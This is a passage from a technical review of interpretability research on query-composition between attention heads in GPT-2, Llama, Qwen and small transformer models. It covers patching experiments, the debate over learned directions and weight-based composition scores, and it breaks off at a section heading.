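The S-inhibition heads give the second "John" 0.51 of their attention on average, and they could write two kinds of information about it. A token signal contains the name and lowers attention to "John" wherever it occurs. A position signal contains the position of the first "John" and lowers attention to that position, whichever name is there.

In an ordinary sentence the two signals agree. To separate them, the researchers ran the model on altered sentences and inserted the S-inhibition heads' output from those runs into the run on the original sentence. One altered sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is still John, so the token signal is unchanged, but his first mention now comes where Mary's was. The table shows all six combinations, with the original order "Mary and John … John" in the first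 row.

| Names in the altered sentence | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | John | second name | 3.55 |
| Alice and Paul … Paul | unrelated | second name | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Mary | second name | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | John | first name | −0.99 |
| Paul and Alice … Paul | unrelated | first name | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Mary | first name | −3.16 |

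A simple sum fits these results well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

Here $P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $T$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, unrelated or inverted token signal. The position signal is more than twice as strong as the token signal. Inverting the position signal alone makes the model prefer John, while inverting the token signal alone does not. When both are inverted, the model prefers John almost as strongly as it normally prefers Mary. The measured values are all slightly higher than the formula's, by 0.28 on average, so a small part of the preference for the right name may come from elsewhere.

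Unlike the earlier test, this experiment let the patched output reach every later component. It shows what information the S-inhibition heads write, while the path-patching test shows that the name movers' queries use that information.

The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their output from sentences with an altered position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in their output from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. The token signal therefore has another source, which may simply be the name at the second "John", where the S-inhibition heads already attend.

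The content of the position signal is less clear. It does not give an absolute position in the text, because lengthening the start of the sentence left the logit difference at 3.57. The researchers expect it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of John, and they link it to the pointer arithmetic described by Olsson and colleagues. But a signal for "the second of the two names" would also fit this result, since a longer start changes neither the distance nor the order. They also did not check whether the duplicate-token heads' OV matrices copy position vectors, or how the induction heads' output comes to contain a position.

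### Can a single direction carry the position signal?

If the position signal only encodes which of two names to avoid, a single direction in the residual stream could carry it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for such a direction and showed that the usual method can give misleading results.

The method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that patching along it, while leaving the rest of the state alone, changes the model's answer as intended. But a direction can combine two unrelated parts, one that varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and one that would affect the output but normally never varies.

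Their toy example has three hidden numbers. For an input $x$ these are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number doesn't affect the output, the second is always zero, and the third carries the input to the output. If we run the network on the input 1 and patch in the state for the input 5 along the direction that weights the first two numbers equally, the hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The two inputs' states differ along this direction only because of the first number, but the patch spreads the difference over the first two. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the input 5, although the patch changed only numbers that normally contribute nothing to the output.

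Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They trained one direction in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last word and both between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They took the patches from sentences with the two names in the opposite order. A fall of 100% in the logit difference means the two names have equal logits on average, and a larger fall means the repeated name has the higher logit on average.

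| What the patch replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

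Replacing the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer, so the layer does not normally pass on the position signal. Yet replacing only one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference, and most of that effect disappeared when the ignored part of the direction was left out. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. Someone who relied on the trained direction alone would have added a false step to the circuit.

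The residual-stream direction passed the test that the MLP direction failed. About 91% of its length lies in the part of the stream that the name movers' query matrices read, against 50% for a random direction. It has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, against about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads also write to it. This is good evidence that the name movers' queries read the signal much as the S-inhibition heads wrote it, without the layer-8 MLP transforming it first.

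The two studies also found effects of similar size. In the earlier experiment, inverting only the position signal in the four S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, a fall of 128%. In the later one, replacing the whole residual stream at the last word, with the same change to the sentence, lowered it by 123.6%. The experiments did not use identical sentences, but the similar results suggest that these four heads supply nearly all the position information that reaches the name movers at the last word.

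### The reply, and a problem with learned directions

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend distributed alignment search, which members of their group had developed. They reject the word "illusion". In their view, a model's representations need not avoid the directions that later weights ignore, so overlap with those directions is ordinary.

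They support this with the same toy network. The third hidden number plainly carries the input, but by their calculation it fails the test, because the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5 once the ignored part is removed. However, this calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than one unit, which weakens the patch. Makelov and colleagues define patching with directions of unit length, and at that length the output is 5, so the third number passes. The misleading direction also passes, because the toy output depends on only one direction in the hidden state, and removing the ignored part of any direction leaves only the part along that one. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works.

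Their second argument is that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers. GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of the task right by their count, so they read this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components contribute to the signal, and that shifting nearly half of the logit difference is a lot for one of them. But both groups agree that the model does not normally store the position signal in the MLP. Their dispute does not affect the link between S-inhibition heads and name movers, which *Interpretability in the Wild* established by replacing the output of whole heads.

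In the table, the trained direction has a larger effect (140.7%) than the whole residual stream that contains it (123.6%). *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the stream must push the answer back by about 17 points. A training objective that rewards larger effects will pick out directions with effects larger than the whole stream's. In the paper's experiments on other tasks, changing only the objective removed most of the excess. Makelov and colleagues trained their direction to change the logit difference as much as possible, so 123.6% is the better estimate of the effect of the model's own signal.

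### What the search left untested

The researchers found the S-inhibition heads because they chose to test the name movers' queries. They skipped the values because name movers copy tokens, and the keys because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that its key probably contains little about the task.

| Later heads | Through queries | Through keys | Through values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | large effect | not tested | not tested |
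| S-inhibition heads | no significant effect | some effect | largest effect |
| Induction heads | no significant effect | effect from two previous-token heads | not reported |

The argument about keys is correct for "Mary" and the first "John", whose keys cannot contain anything about the second "John" because of the causal mask. But the queries still need something in those keys to match, such as the name or its position, and earlier heads may have helped to write it. The argument does not cover the second "John", whose key can contain the fact that the name is a repeat, and the duplicate-token heads write at that position. If the name movers' keys use what those heads write there, K-composition also helps to keep attention off the second "John".

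The lack of a query effect on the S-inhibition heads is hard to interpret because the altered copies had different names but the same grammar. If these heads use grammatical information in their queries to find the second "John", patching it would have changed nothing, since it was the same in both versions. The researchers say they could not explain these heads' attention patterns.

The result is more informative about the induction heads. A query-based induction head would depend on an earlier head that finds the first "John". The altered copies contain no repeated name to find, so patching should have exposed such a head. Olsson and colleagues had reported evidence of pointer arithmetic in GPT-2, but heads 5.5 and 6.9 do not seem to use it on this task.

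The mechanism probably has other parts outside the 26 heads. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when every other head's output was replaced by an average. But the researchers also searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and the largest gap they found was 3.09, nearly the size of the model's logit difference. Backup heads, which take over when the name movers are removed, make these results harder to interpret.

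### GPT-2 medium and a second task

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* repeated the search in GPT-2 medium, a larger model with 24 layers. Patching into the queries of its name movers again identified a small group of inhibition heads: 12.3, 13.4 and a third that the paper lists as 13.13 in some places and 13.14 in others.

GPT-2 medium also has a head, 19.1, that attends to the second mention of the repeated name and directly lowers that name's logit. Measured by path patching, it is the most important single head for the answer. The model therefore avoids the repeated name in two ways, only one of which works by changing a later head's query.

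The researchers then looked at a task with no names. A typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ends with a question about the pencil's color. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colors, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. About 78% of the most important heads were the same as in the name task. The inhibition heads were active too, but they spread their attention over all the colors, including the correct one.

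To correct this, the researchers forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to attend only to the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. It was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only head 19.1. The name movers' attention to the wrong colors fell by 8.7% on average, as expected from the circuit in the name task.

The researchers had to know the right answer to choose which colors to suppress, which makes the rise in accuracy less impressive. The change in the name movers' attention is more informative, because it suggests that inhibition heads can steer later heads away from any token they attend to, even one that isn't a name. But this intervention let the inhibition heads' output reach every later component, so it is weaker evidence for Q-composition than the path patching on names.

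### Solving the task without composition

A model does not need Q-composition to do this task. Adhikari trained very small models on sequences of three names and found that a one-layer model with two heads gets every sequence right. Heads in the same layer cannot read each other's output, so these two cannot compose.

The first of the two heads attends to both opening names and raises their logits. The second raises the correct name's logit and lowers the repeated name's. When the model adds the two outputs, the contributions to the repeated name's logit roughly cancel, while the correct name's logit stays raised. A single head could not do this, and gave each name a probability of about 0.5. Head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium similarly lowers the repeated name's logit at the output.

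Adhikari's other model, with two layers and one head in each, did use composition, mainly through queries and values. Adhikari takes this as a hint that composition is easier to learn than two separate heads in one layer. The comparison is not quite even, since each head in the two-layer model was twice as wide. The two models show that success on the task is not evidence of Q-composition, even in a model with enough layers for it.

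### Other training runs and other models

Models with the same architecture can end up with different circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in random seed. All six got 98.9% to 99.8% of the task right. The researchers replaced the output of some heads at the last word with those heads' output on a sentence that repeated the other name, and found the smallest set of heads for which this made the model switch names in more than 90% of cases. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while each of the other five models needed two.

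The differences are larger between model families. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, studied three models with about a billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, and OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. Xu selected groups of heads by their attention patterns, replaced each group's output with its average, and measured how often the right name was still the top prediction. The table gives the change in that rate in percentage points.

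| Model | Accuracy before | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Name movers | S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −1 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −3 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | −1 | −18 | +1 |

The most important group differs in each model. Some effects also don't show up in accuracy. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. In Pythia, removing the name movers alone slightly helped, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads made the wrong name score higher than the right one on average.

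One of Xu's figures is probably wrong. Xu reports that GPT-2 small cannot do the task. In Xu's run, the model ranked the right name first only 13% of the time and above the repeated name only 57% of the time. *Interpretability in the Wild* found that it ranked the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and He and colleagues' results agree. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), another study of GPT-2 small, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The most likely explanation is a fault in Xu's GPT-2 run, which would not affect the results for the three larger models.

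Xu's results show that the GPT-2 circuit is not the standard solution, but they are weak evidence of how common Q-composition is. Xu counts a head as an S-inhibition head if, at the last word, it attends much more to the repeated name than to the correct one. Such a head might change a later head's query, or it might lower the repeated name's logit directly, as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 medium, and removing the whole head does not show which. All three models use rotary encoding, so they have no position vectors to copy and must build anything like GPT-2's position signal another way.

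## What other cases of query-composition are known?

Outside the name-picking circuit, researchers have reported Q-composition in models that range from a four-layer toy to Llama-70B. The strength of the evidence varies. A case is *patched* if researchers changed or blocked what reaches a later head's query from an identified earlier head, and measured the effect. It is *content only* if they showed that a query holds some piece of information but did not find the head that supplied it. It is *inferred* if they deduced the connection from where the heads attend and what they write. An inferred case may well be right, but the earlier head could also be working by another route.

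### Argument names in Python docstrings

Programmers describe what a Python function does in a short text called a docstring. In one common style, the docstring has a line for each of the function's arguments, starting with ":param" and the argument's name, in the same order as the function's definition. If the definition lists load, size, files and last, and the docstring has described load and size, the next name should be files. A small language model with four layers and no MLPs predicts the right name about 75% of the time.

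The model could do this by counting lines, so the researchers added extra names to the definition to make counting give a wrong answer. The model then had to find the last argument described, look it up in the definition and take the name after it. Its accuracy fell to 56%, still far above the 17% expected from chance.

Call the last described argument B and the next one C. The prompt ends with the ":param" that C should follow.

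1. Head 1.4 acts as an induction head. From the last ":param" it attends to the token after the previous ":param", which is B, and writes B at the last position.
2. In the definition, head 1.4 also copies B to the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies it from there to C.
3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6, at the last position, attend to all the argument names, but about twice as much to C. They copy C to the output.

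On this account, step 1 puts B into the queries of heads 3.0 and 3.6, and step 2 puts B into the key at C, so the queries match that key. This combines Q- and K-composition, much as Elhage and colleagues described for induction heads that match more than one token.

To trace B, the researchers swapped it for a random word in the docstring and inserted each head's output from that run into the normal run. Replacing head 1.4's output at the last position made the answer much worse. But the replacement reached every later component, and the researchers labelled the connections Q, K or V based on the heads' behaviour, so this case of query-composition is inferred.

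The inference is strong because the last position is the destination for heads 3.0 and 3.6. What head 1.4 writes there can enter their keys or values only if they attend to that position, and they attend mainly to the argument names. Without MLPs, the remaining alternatives are that a head in layer 2 passes the information on, or that head 1.4 affects the output directly, since it copies B and B is one of the wrong answers. Path patching from head 1.4 into the queries of heads 3.0 and 3.6 would distinguish between these possibilities.

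To check the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the output of all but eight heads, and the model still chose the right name 42% of the time. When they left three more heads intact, this rose to 58%, slightly above the unmodified model's accuracy.

The same model has a position signal that comes from the causal mask. Head 1.4 has to prefer the most recent ":param" line to earlier ones. Swapping the position embeddings of the two described arguments barely changed this preference, but swapping head 0.4's attention patterns at those two positions reversed it. Head 0.4 attends less to the start token at later positions, and this signal enters head 1.4 through the keys at the source positions.

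### Pointers in an encoder-decoder model

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, did patch the connection. Their model has an encoder that reads the prompt and a decoder that writes the answer, each with two layers of eight heads. The decoder gets information about the prompt through cross-attention heads, which form their queries from the decoder's tokens and their keys and values from the encoder's output.

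The model learns small made-up functions from examples. A prompt might ask for "A S B" and state that A is red, B is blue, D is pink, and "B S D" gives pink, blue, pink. Here S is a function that outputs the colour of the third symbol, then of the first, then of the third again, so the answer for "A S B" is blue, red, blue. The model got 94% of new problems right.

It produces the first colour, blue, as follows:

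1. In the encoder, heads mark each colour in the function's definition with the place of its symbol. The first "pink" gets the mark "third", because D is the third token of "B S D".
2. Other encoder heads mark each colour with the place of its symbol in the question. "Blue" also gets the mark "third", because B is the third token of "A S B".
3. A head in the decoder's first layer, Dec-cross-0.6, attends from the decoder's start token to the first colour of the definition's output. It copies "third" to the start token.
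4. The output head in the next layer, Dec-cross-1.5, uses "third" in its query. This matches the key at "blue", and the head copies that colour to the output.

In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, an earlier version of the study, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) patch one direct path into the output head at a time, replacing the earlier head's output on that path with its average and keeping every other path at its normal value. They also do the reverse, averaging every path but one. The first test shows whether a head is necessary and the second whether it is sufficient, and these can differ when several heads do the same job. They measure how often the output head attends most strongly to the correct next colour.

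Dec-cross-0.6 was the dominant contributor to the output head's query. When Tang and colleagues removed it and two similar heads, the output head's queries no longer grouped by the symbol's position. They thus identified both the main head that contributes to the query and the information it contributes.

They also tested from the key side whether the match depends on position. They swapped the position information of the question's two symbols where it enters the encoder heads and kept the output head's queries fixed. The output head's attention moved to the colour that now had the matching position, while random shuffles had no such effect. Accuracy fell only to 76%, because two other decoder heads also write colours to the output.

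A second model, with three layers in each part and four heads per layer, developed the same kinds of heads. But both models are small and specialised, and moving the function symbol from the middle of the expression to the front reduced the first model's accuracy to chance.

The architecture also largely determined the type of composition. A cross-attention head gets its keys and values from the encoder, and the decoder can't change them, so an earlier decoder head can affect it only through its query. This case shows that Q-composition can carry a pointer, but it is weak evidence about how often GPT-style models use it, because their queries, keys and values all come from the same stream and earlier heads can affect any of them.

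### The class of a sentence in Qwen3-4B

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a larger, general-purpose model with 36 layers. The prompts contain sentences, each followed by an arrow and a made-up label, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments. Each prompt ends with a new sentence and an arrow, and the model has to supply the label.

About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence at the label that follows it. The class later serves as the label's key, which makes this K-composition. At the final arrow, about ninety heads in higher layers, called readers, attend to the labels whose keys match the class of the new sentence and copy them. For this match to work, the class of the new sentence must be in the readers' queries.

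Gao and Gao replaced the new sentence with one of the other class and measured the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The margin fell by 1.33 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which cuts the odds of the right label to about a quarter of what they were. They then restored the original sentence and replaced only the outputs of heads 22.10 and 23.26 at the arrow with those from the altered run. The margin fell by 0.53, or 40% of the full effect. Doing the same with random pairs of heads from the same layers lowered it by less than 0.05.

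To find out where this output acts, they repeated the patch while holding other parts of the model at their normal values:

| Held at normal values | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| nothing | −0.53 |
| queries in layers 24–29 | −0.14 |
| queries in layers 24–35 | −0.04 |
| queries in layers 24–35 and the late MLPs | −0.01 |
| late MLPs only | −0.66 |

Fixing the later queries removes 93% of the effect, so later heads read the class through their queries. The experiment blocks one route and measures the remaining effect, whereas path patching opens a single route. It does not show whether the two heads reach those queries directly or through MLPs. It also covers every head in the later layers at once, so it does not measure the effect for any single pair of heads.

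The two heads' output is almost perpendicular to the class direction in the keys, with a cosine of 0.07. This is possible because a QK matrix can match any query direction to any key direction. By squared length, 64% of the two heads' output lies in the directions that the readers' query matrices use to tell the classes apart, compared with 4% for a random set of the same number of directions. A search for earlier heads that write the same vector on both sides of the match would have missed this pair.

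The pair is also specific to Qwen3-4B. In SmolLM3-3B, the effect is divided among more heads, and no pair accounts for 40% of it. In Llama-3.2-3B, the effect is spread over layers 10 to 27. Even in Qwen3-4B, these two heads account for less than half of the effect of changing the sentence.

### A signal that switches the readers on

The readers' queries contain a second signal that indicates whether any label has appeared more than once. If none has, the readers put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. A token that absorbs a head's unneeded attention in this way is called an attention sink.

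Sixteen duplicate-token heads in layers 1 to 9 detect repeated labels. Heads in layers 20 to 23 then collect the result from all the labels and bring it to the final arrow, where it appears as a single direction in the residual stream. Replacing these later heads' values with those from a prompt with different repetition moved the signal by 93% to 100% of the difference between the prompts.

Gao and Gao added this direction at the arrow in prompts with no repeated labels. In three readers, the sink's score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 relative to the matching label's, while random directions of the same length moved it by at most 0.2. The signal shifts the sink and the labels by different amounts, so softmax does not cancel it.

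They then tested whether the direction acts through the queries. With the duplicate-token heads removed, adding the direction raised the margin to 0.58 above normal. When they deleted the direction only from the queries of twenty readers, the margin fell to 0.43 above normal. At double strength, the margins were 0.90 and 0.61 above normal. Deleting a random direction instead did not reduce the margin.

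Gao and Gao conclude that a quarter to a third of the signal's effect passes through these queries. But removing the duplicate-token heads had by itself raised the margin by 0.15, and measured from that higher margin, the share is 35% to 39%. The rest goes through heads and MLPs they have not identified. The test gave the same qualitative result in SmolLM3 and Llama, where the share ranged from 12% to 79% depending on the model and signal strength.

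One experiment links the collecting heads to the signal and another links the signal to the readers' queries, but no experiment patches the heads' output into those queries. The finding still counts as patched, but the link between writer and reader is weaker than it is for the class of the sentence.

### Objects in boxes

Llama-7B uses Q-composition to track which object is in which box. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave it descriptions of seven boxes in the form "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...", followed by "Box F contains the". The model answered correctly 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

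They searched backwards from the answer with path patching. For each connection they replaced the earlier head's output with its value from a text with different boxes, objects and question, and computed

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{original}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct object. A score of −0.2 means that the patch removed a fifth of that probability. They kept the connections with the most negative scores, then dropped heads that contributed less than 1% to the circuit's accuracy. This left 72 heads in four groups:

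1. Five structure readers gather information about the phrase "The apple is in Box F" at its box label.
2. Twenty position detectors bring this information to the "F" in the question. They write where the right object is.
3. Seven position transmitters copy that position to the last token, "the".
4. Forty value fetchers, also at the last token, use the position in their queries. They attend to "apple" and copy it.

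The transmitters connect to the fetchers through Q-composition, and the earlier connections in the chain are V-composition. In the name-picking circuit, one group of heads similarly copies a position to the last token, and another group uses that position in its queries.

Path patching shows where the transmitters' output goes, and a separate experiment tested whether that output carries a position. Suppose one text lists boxes holding a document, a pot and a cross and asks about the first box, while another text asks about its own third box. If a head carries the position "third", patching its output from the second text into the first should make the model answer "cross", even though that is the wrong answer to the first text and the word does not appear in the second. Using a trained selection of heads, Prakash and colleagues found that five of the seven transmitters carry positional information.

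Because Llama-7B uses rotary encoding, it has to compute this position signal itself. Prakash and colleagues have early evidence that the signal measures position from the start of the list of boxes. This fits Nanda's conjecture that attention heads pass each other positions in units other than tokens. It also shows that rotary encoding rules out only the simplest way to do Q-composition based on positions.

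The circuit by itself matched the full model's accuracy, but heads outside it evidently perform some of the same functions. Removing the seven transmitters from the full model lowered its accuracy to 23%, still above chance, while removing them from the isolated circuit lowered the circuit's accuracy to 2%.

Further training seems to strengthen the mechanism. Goat-7B, a version of Llama-7B trained on arithmetic, got 82% of the box questions right. A new search in Goat found the same four groups, connected by the same types of composition, but with 28 transmitters and 68 fetchers. Inserting the output of Goat's transmitters into Llama raised Llama's accuracy, which suggests that Goat's fetchers receive better position information.

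*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) later extended the idea of such pointers to stories. It uses the name "lookback" for pointers that help a model keep track of what characters believe.

### Suppressing a word the model is about to repeat

In GPT-2 small, the name movers that receive a signal through their queries also send signals to the queries of later heads. The best understood of these later heads is 10.7, which *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studied on both web text and the name task.

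Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. Head 10.7 takes this prediction into its query, attends to the "love" already in the text and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. When they removed everything else that the head does, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across web text.

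Much of the evidence about the query comes from the model's weights. One test took the vector that predicts each token in the vocabulary, used it as the query input, and compared the resulting query with the key of every token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the query best matched the predicted token's own key. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, so the head could have been matching similar vectors. A control test therefore used the vector for a token that the model has just read as the query input. Tokens then matched themselves much less often, so the head responds specifically to predictions.

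The test on real text supports the same conclusion. McDougall and colleagues let the head move information only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model, at that point, ranked as most likely to come next, and the head kept 95.2% of its effect. But any earlier head or MLP can contribute to a prediction, so on ordinary text the evidence shows what information the head's query depends on without identifying a particular component that supplied it.

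In the name task the writers are known. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 write "Mary" at the last word, and head 10.7 then attends to "Mary" and lowers her logit, though not by enough to change the answer. (The third name mover, 10.0, is in the same layer as 10.7 and cannot affect it.) McDougall and colleagues took the difference between the head's attention scores for the two names,

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,(x_{\text{Mary}} - x_{\text{John}})$$

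where $x_i$ is the residual stream at the last word, and split both sides by the component that wrote them. The largest terms had 9.6 and 9.9 on the query side and the first MLP on the key side. This is the query-side term of the four-term formula, measured as a difference between two sources.

They also intervened on the connection by changing the name movers' output and passing the change on only to the queries of later heads, with the layer normalisation factor fixed. In one version they removed the part of the output that predicts "Mary", and in another they kept only that part. It explained only some of the name movers' influence on head 10.7. When they split the attention scores in the same way, the rest of the output was slightly more important than that part for both name movers. McDougall and colleagues do not know what the rest represents.

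The same gap appears on web text. Computing the head's attention from the predicted tokens alone recovered only 25% of its effect. Grouping related words, such as singulars and plurals, and fitting a correction for each token raised this to 61%. The connection from the name movers to head 10.7 is well supported, but the information it carries is only partly understood.

The name movers also affect the queries of backup heads, but in the opposite way. A backup head copies names, but attends less to a name that the name movers have already copied. If a researcher removes the name movers, the backup heads attend more to the name and do part of the copying instead. The removal also leaves head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, with less to suppress. Those two heads account for 39% of the model's recovery.

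The name task contains two Q-compositions in a row, both at the last word. The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries, and the name movers' output then changes the queries of later heads.

### A selection rule in Llama-70B

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) studies tasks in which a model must pick the items in a list that satisfy a condition. In Llama-70B, certain middle-layer heads attend from the last token to the items that qualify. To test whether these heads' queries encode the condition, the researchers moved a query from one prompt to another.

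Suppose one prompt lists a peach, a hammer and a violin and asks for the fruit, and a second lists a bus, an apple and a chair and asks for the vehicle. In the second prompt, a filter head attends to "bus". If its query is replaced with the one from the first prompt, it should attend to "apple" instead. The researchers found this kind of shift, with the patched head attending to the item in the new list that satisfies the old condition. The shift still occurred when they stored the queries before rotary encoding and let the model apply the encoding after patching. The query therefore specifies what to look for and contains little information about where it is.

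This is direct evidence about the query, since the researchers changed nothing else in the head. It does not show which earlier heads supplied the condition, so the grade is "content only". But if both prompts end with the same token, some earlier head must have supplied it, because the words stating the condition come before that token and only attention heads move information between positions.

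The same reasoning does not apply to heads that attend to their own position. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) tests explanations of induction heads, one of which adds eight paths from the current token through a first-layer head into the induction head's query. Several of these first-layer heads attend largely to the current token, so they pass on a transformed version of it. Head 0.5 in the docstring model is similar. Forcing it to attend only to its own position reduced the logit difference by less than 0.1. Such paths meet the definition of Q-composition, but they bring no information from elsewhere in the text into the query. Counting them would make Q-composition look more common, even though they do not add to what a head can do.

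### What the cases share and where they differ

In all these cases, the later head's relevant query is at the last position, where the model is about to produce its answer. This suits Q-composition because the question usually comes after the material that contains the answer, and the causal mask prevents the keys in that material from including information about the question. But the pattern may also reflect how researchers search. They measure the next token after a prompt and trace the computation back, so they are most likely to find heads that act at the last position. Finding Q-composition in the middle of a text would need a different kind of experiment.

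An earlier head has to bring information to the last position, where the later head usually uses it in its query to choose between candidates already in the text. The later head then copies the chosen token or, in head 10.7's case, lowers its logit. In the docstring model, the encoder-decoder and Qwen, earlier heads also have to prepare the keys, so K-composition is just as necessary. Head 10.7 instead mostly matches its query against the tokens' identities.

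Duplicate-token heads supply information for queries in both GPT-2 small's name-picking circuit and Qwen. In GPT-2 small, the signal from a repeated name turns attention away from that name, whereas in Qwen, the readers attend to the labels only because of the signal from a repeated label.

The cases differ most in how many heads are involved. In the encoder-decoder, one head supplies most of the input to the output head's query, while in Llama-7B seven heads supply input to the queries of forty heads. In Qwen, two heads provide 40% of the effect and the rest has no clear source. Query-composition seems to involve more heads in larger models, but the comparison is rough because researchers studied different tasks with different methods.

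The table also includes the model that searches trees from the goal upwards. In that model, the first head copies the goal to the last position, and the second head's query depends on the copied goal.

| Task and model | Earlier head → later head | What enters the query | Main test | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up functions, small encoder-decoder | Dec-cross-0.6 → Dec-cross-1.5 | place of a symbol | path patching: 0.6 contributes most | patched |
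| Sentence labels, Qwen3-4B | 22.10 and 23.26 → heads in layers 24–35 | class of the new sentence | fixing later queries removes 93% of the pair's effect | patched |
| Sentence labels, Qwen3-4B | heads in layers 20–23 → twenty readers | whether a label has repeated | deleting the signal from queries removes a quarter to a third of its effect | patched, in two steps |
| Objects in boxes, Llama-7B | 7 transmitters → 40 fetchers | position of the object | path patching: full circuit matches the model's 66% accuracy | patched |
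| Name task, GPT-2 small | 9.6 and 9.9 → 10.7 | predicted name, and something unidentified | edited output passed only to later queries | patched |
| Web text, GPT-2 small | not identified → 10.7 | predicted next token | weights: 95.72% of tokens match themselves | content only |
| Filtering lists, Llama-70B | not identified → filter heads | the condition | moving the query moves attention | content only |
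| Docstrings, four-layer model | 1.4 → 3.0 and 3.6 | last described argument | head patching: eight heads reach 42%, full model 56% | inferred |
| Searching trees, six-layer model | first head → second head | the goal | classifier finds the goal only after the first layer | inferred |

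## Can query-composition be found from the weights alone?

Patching requires a researcher to choose a task, write pairs of prompts and decide which later heads to test. A model's weights are the same for every prompt, so a score computed from them could cover every pair of an earlier and a later head at once. GPT-2 small has 9,504 such pairs. Weight-based scores pick out parts of its name-picking circuit. However, the original score does badly in a model of this size, and researchers have tested the newer ones mainly on heads they already understood.

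### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues introduced the standard measure, the composition score. For queries it is

$$C_Q = \frac{\lVert W_{QK}^\top\, W'_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^\top \rVert_F \; \lVert W'_{OV} \rVert_F}$$

where $W_{QK}$ belongs to the later head and $W'_{OV}$ to the earlier one. The product in the numerator comes from the query-side term of the attention score. $W'_{OV}$ turns the earlier head's input into what that head writes. $W_{QK}^\top$ takes this output as input to the query and returns the direction that a source's stream would need for the best match. If the later head's query ignores everything the earlier head writes, the product is zero.

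The Frobenius norm measures the size of the product as the typical length of its output when the inputs are random and vary equally in every direction. The denominator removes the overall scale, so doubling all of one head's weights leaves the score unchanged.

The K-composition score uses $W_{QK}$ in place of $W_{QK}^\top$, so leaving out the transpose gives the score for K-composition instead. Since $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, its transpose is $W_K^\top W_Q$. The transpose therefore determines whether the earlier head's output is multiplied by $W_Q$, which forms queries, or $W_K$, which forms keys. The denominator is the same in both versions because transposing a matrix doesn't change its norm.

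The score can range from 0 to 1, but unrelated heads score above 0. If two heads' directions are random relative to each other, the average squared score is one divided by the width of the stream. For GPT-2 small this gives a typical score of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues therefore subtracted the score they measured for random matrices of the same shapes. Even two heads that use exactly the same 64 directions, all with equal strength, score only 0.125. A score near 1 requires a single direction to dominate both heads.

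### A complete connection with a low score

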